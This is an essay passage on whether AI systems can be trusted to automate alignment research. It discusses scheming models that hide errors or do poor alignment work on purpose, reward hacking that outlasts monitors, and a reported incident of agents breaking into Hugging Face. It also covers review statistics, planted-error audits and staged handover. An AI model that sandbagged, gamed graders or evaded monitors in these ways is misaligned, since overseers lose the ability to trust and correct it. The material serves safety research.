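Scheming makes evaluation harder, because reviewers have to catch errors that the system has hidden on purpose. It also makes success in other fields less reassuring. Excellent work by an AI in biology is normally some evidence that it can do good alignment research too, but a schemer could do good work in biology and poor work in alignment.

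Carlsmith sees several ways to proceed despite the danger of scheming. The first capable AI researchers may not scheme at all, since an agent can run a well-defined experiment without long-term goals. If they would scheme by default, developers might be able to detect or prevent it. As a last resort, developers could give a scheming system only work that they can check very thoroughly, while blocking its other ways of doing harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

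There seems to be less time now than when Carlsmith published the essay in April 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland to move his median forecast for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027.

### Judging the work or judging its source

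A reviewer can evaluate a piece of work by examining the work itself or how it was produced. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. For example, a physicist can judge a string theory textbook by checking its arguments, while someone who can't follow the physics can still ask who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it.

Most real judgements of a piece of work depend on both the work itself and what we believe about whoever produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove much less. Similarly, a persuasive paper is weaker evidence if its author is much better at writing persuasively than its readers are at finding mistakes.

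Reviewers of human research usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They know less about what an AI system is trying to do, so they may need to check its papers more closely than a colleague's.

AI can help with both kinds of evaluation. People judging a piece of work can have AI systems split a hard question into easier ones, or debate it in front of a human judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. These methods may have limits. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could use them to assess new research in string theory.

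Researchers can judge the process by studying whether good behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. For example, they could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which they can still mark. Good results would be some evidence that the model would also do well at difficulty 3, which they can't mark. A scheming model could undermine this evidence by behaving well only where it expects people to check.

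### One result people can test and one they can't

Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research before conceptual research because experiments have settled many disputes in physics and biology, whereas disagreements in philosophy and futurism tend to persist. He doesn't count all theory as conceptual research. He points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance but made predictions that people could test.

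Suppose an agent reports that a training method halves how often a model lies under pressure. An independent team repeats the training and gives both the original and retrained models 200 questions the agent has never seen. If the original model lies on 40 and the retrained one lies on 20, the difference is unlikely to be luck. The team can also check whether the retrained model refuses more harmless requests, and whether the method works on a different model. None of these checks requires trusting the agent or understanding why the method works.

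The team's experiment supports a claim about the 200 questions, but any wider claim needs further evidence. The team still has to judge whether the questions resemble the situations that matter. In Anthropic's August study, for instance, training greatly improved scores on deception benchmarks but improved results in a broader audit much less.

Suppose an agent writes a long argument that the next model, which will be smarter than its reviewers, will stay safe. The agent claims that training has given the model good aims, that these aims will survive further training, and that the model will act on them even if it gets a chance to take control. Reviewers can check the logic and test parts of the argument on smaller models. If a small model loses its aims in further training, that is evidence against the argument.

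If the small model keeps its aims, we still don't know whether the larger model would take control, because nobody can safely give it the chance and watch what happens. The agent's record is of limited help, since its earlier arguments were about weaker models. The company should therefore not rely on this argument to give the model more freedom, even if no reviewer can find a mistake in it.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher mainly through experimental work. But he accepts that a safety case for the researcher would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the results of many experiments into one estimate of the risk. Much of the sceptics' argument concerns this step.

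### Reviewing 1,000 results

Even when people can check each result, a fairly good review process can let through many unsound results if it receives a large volume of poor research. Suppose agents produce 1,000 claimed results, of which 100 are sound. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones. They accept 90 of each, so half of the accepted results are unsound.

In general, if $p$ is the share of claims that are sound, $a$ the share of sound claims that reviewers accept, and $b$ the share of unsound claims they accept, then

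$$\text{share of accepted claims that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)b}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If half the claims had been sound, only 10% of the claims that the same reviewers accepted would have been wrong. So producing fewer, better claims can help as much as improving the review.

The company could also have a second reviewer check every result the first accepted, and keep only those that both accept. The table assumes that both reviewers are equally accurate and that the second accepts 90% of the sound results the first accepted. The benefit of adding the second reviewer depends on how often both miss the same errors.

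| Unsound results missed by the first reviewer that the second also misses | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 81 | 45 | 36% |
| 100% | 81 | 90 | 53% |

If the reviewers share all their blind spots, the second one catches no errors and only rejects some sound work.

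Two copies of the same AI model may miss nearly all the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about AI code review. Models from the same family share their design, training data and rewards, so the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that a single model misses it.

An AI author and an AI reviewer can share blind spots. If both misunderstand the same statistical method, the author will misuse it and the reviewer will approve the result. Suppose AI reviewers accept 90 sound results and also review 900 unsound ones. If shared blind spots raise the share of unsound results they accept from 10% to 30%, they would accept 270 unsound results instead of 90, and three quarters of all accepted results would be unsound instead of half.

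AI systems don't all miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, so the others caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed.

The seven planted errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information from a paper. Reviewers of automated research should therefore have a list of what every report must contain, and access to the original records. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the combined systems may have flagged a lot of sound work. The planted errors may also differ from the errors in real papers.

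### When ten papers count as one

Shared errors can also mislead people who combine individually correct results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an agent that produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The papers look reassuring together, but they may all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

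Suppose a company initially thinks its new model is equally likely to be honest or scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 tries. After ten passes, the company would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model would pass every test if it is. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then

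$$\frac{0.9\times0.5^{10}+0.1}{(0.9\times0.5^{10}+0.1)+1}\approx 0.09$$

The risk is about 9%, roughly 90 times the company's estimate. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would barely change that figure, so a single experiment that tested the assumption would be more useful than all of them.

The company can account for shared assumptions it knows about, but it may not notice others. Agents may share assumptions because they have the same training, and human reviewers often have similar biases. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that current methods of scalable oversight solve the problem. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions can make each one easier to answer, but someone still has to work out how uncertainty in one answer affects the others.

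### Wrong research that looks right

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a company could wrongly conclude that a model is safe even if none of the AI systems doing its research is scheming. Some alignment research tasks, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in real use, have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. If people reward research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people tend to miss.

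Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers might not look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Human research also contains errors, but later experiments often expose them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until new experiments and special relativity changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a wrong safety assessment, because the first clear sign of the error could be a catastrophe.

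The economics blogger Nicholas Decker rejects this view in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. He compares alignment with aviation safety, where engineers test aircraft, build in redundancy, and fix each problem as they find it. The post answers with a parable about a man whose slow and rather dim demon masters beat him for every mistake. He learns to avoid beatings, and the demons take his good behaviour as a sign that they can safely make him powerful.

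Decker's comparison works well for faults that show up in testing and do limited damage, as in much of the security work that companies now give to AI. It is weaker for a model that behaves differently when it has more power, because tests on a less powerful model may not reveal the fault.

### Whether the solver must be aligned first

Another objection is that people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could trust an AI system to solve it. Carlsmith thinks many critics of automated alignment research have this in mind. They expect that people would have to make much more progress before the first automated researcher was safe to use, though they don't insist that people do everything themselves.

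Carlsmith replies that aligning a system that matches the best human researchers is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that models of the time were actively scheming. Companies need to recheck that belief for each new model, especially after agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The objection is harder to answer for a long chain of models, in which each model helps judge whether the next is safe. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a scheming model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. After a mistake, the scheming model helps assess its successor, so later assessments are less reliable.

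### Christiano's argument about rewards

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human ratings, gave a related warning in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. The published version of his lectures, by Christiano and Wiblin, opens with a summary of his argument, which is that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. According to the summary, no proposed fix is dependable yet.

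A simple calculation shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a model earns 1 point for success and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it cheating. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of attempts, and the rest succeed, cheating earns an average of

$$(1-d)-d = 1-2d$$

Suppose an AI in training scores 1 point for success, including cheating that goes undetected, and −1 for cheating that a monitor catches. On a hard task where honest work succeeds 20% of the time, honest work earns 0.2 points on average. Cheating that the monitor catches 60% of the time earns −0.2, so training discourages it. Cheating that the monitor catches only 10% of the time earns 0.8, so training encourages it. A larger penalty can help if the monitor catches some attempts, but it has no effect on cheating that the monitor never catches.

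If automated safety research is rewarded for a reviewer's approval, training could produce agents that are good at getting approval, whether or not their research is right. Christiano expects people to need AI to review more of the work, because large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for them to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*.

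*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a MIRI report, finds that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. It is less clear how far the habit spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to grading or hacking.

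This result counts against the idea that rewarding a model for cheating must corrupt all its behaviour. But the model also behaved badly on other requests when a prompt told it that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. The result is therefore less reassuring for automated research, where agents often know that someone will grade their work.

### Checkable problems and independent replication

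A company can reduce these risks by starting with problems whose solutions people can check, as Carlsmith recommends. An independent team can then repeat an experiment without trusting the AI that designed it, which partly answers the objection that the AI doing the research must be aligned first. Such checks also expose many results that look right but aren't. They help much less with an overall safety assessment, where the difficult part is deciding what all the experiments imply.

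Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to study that harder judgement. Researchers could give agents questions from projects finished after the agents' training data ends, so the answers exist but the agents haven't seen them. They could also use problems whose answers experts can judge but non-experts can't. If a method of AI-assisted review brings non-experts closer to the experts' answers, it may also help experts judge work that is slightly beyond them.

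Independent replication is the best response to shared errors, provided it is really independent. If another copy of the same model reruns the code, it may catch a faulty run but accept the same bad assumption. A model from another company would probably share fewer of its blind spots. Better still, a person could design a new experiment to answer the same question without first seeing how the agent answered it.

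Neither approach fully answers Christiano. One possible response is to reward models for how they work as well as for their results. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company Goodfire has used signals from inside models to penalise cheating during training. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. Training against a detector could also make that detector less reliable, so a company should keep other detectors out of training and use them only for measurement.

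Developers could also give some reward for honestly reporting failure. In the calculation above, this would raise the value of honest work on hard tasks, making cheating less attractive. The reward would have to be small enough that the model still tried to succeed.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A company can test reviewers of research by planting faults, as it does to test human approvers, if it also mixes in results known to be sound. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a collection of research while another team tries to find them with AI help.

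The results can also reveal how much of the unlabelled research is sound. In the example of 1,000 results, reviewers accepted 18% of everything. If tests show that they accept 90% of sound results and 10% of unsound ones, then the share of results that are sound is

$$p=\frac{0.18-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.1$$

The company now estimates that about half of the accepted results are wrong, though it can't yet tell which ones. But the estimate depends heavily on how well the planted errors match real ones. If reviewers accept 15% of real unsound results, only 4% of the claims are sound, and 80% of the accepted ones are wrong.

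Planting several errors in one copy of a paper requires fewer reviews than planting one error per copy, but it may distort the test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 12 errors per paper, spread over three copies. AI reviewers detected an error about 5 percentage points less often when the worst other error in the copy was blatant than when it was clear. The 95% interval ran from about 12 points less often to 1 point more often, so the difference could be due to chance. A company that can run more reviews could put each error in its own copy.

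Planted errors mainly address the objection that automated research can be plausible but wrong. They can also expose shared blind spots if the company compares which errors each reviewer misses. They provide little evidence about whether reviewers would catch errors that a scheming agent has hidden on purpose.

### Handing over work in stages

The company can give automated researchers more responsibility as the evidence for trusting them improves, so it doesn't have to decide all at once. The following stages are an example.

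| Agents' work | People's work | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run experiments that people designed | Choose the questions and interpret the results | Independent teams reproduce a random sample |
| Design experiments within an approved direction | Check that the tests measure the right thing | Reviewers catch most planted errors, including bad assumptions |
| Propose new directions and measures | Choose among them and write the safety assessment | Agents do well on finished projects whose results they haven't seen |
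| Draft the safety assessment | Decide whether the evidence is strong enough | People keep this decision |

The main advantage of automating safety research in stages is that the early stages require little trust. An agent that only runs experiments can be useful even if nobody would trust it to judge a new model. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the company also has recent experience with a similar system. As agents do more research, other agents can do more checking.

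Staging therefore partly answers the objection that people must align the solver first. It doesn't remove shared errors, since agents at one stage may produce the evidence for moving to the next. The company should require some evidence at each stage from people or from unrelated models, and move agents back a stage if test results get worse.

Implicit Assumptions' *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover might seem fine at first but leave little room for error if the agents later fail. The company can guard against this by setting the conditions for each stage in advance and continuing to plant errors even after a long run of good results.

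Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan that ends by giving agents primary responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task. It would be hard to confirm that agents were better at tasks that people judge badly. Carlsmith's plan doesn't need that final step. Agents could do most of the research without waiting for every review, while people reviewed the work and intervened when they found a problem. People would still need enough time to find problems before the company acted on the results.
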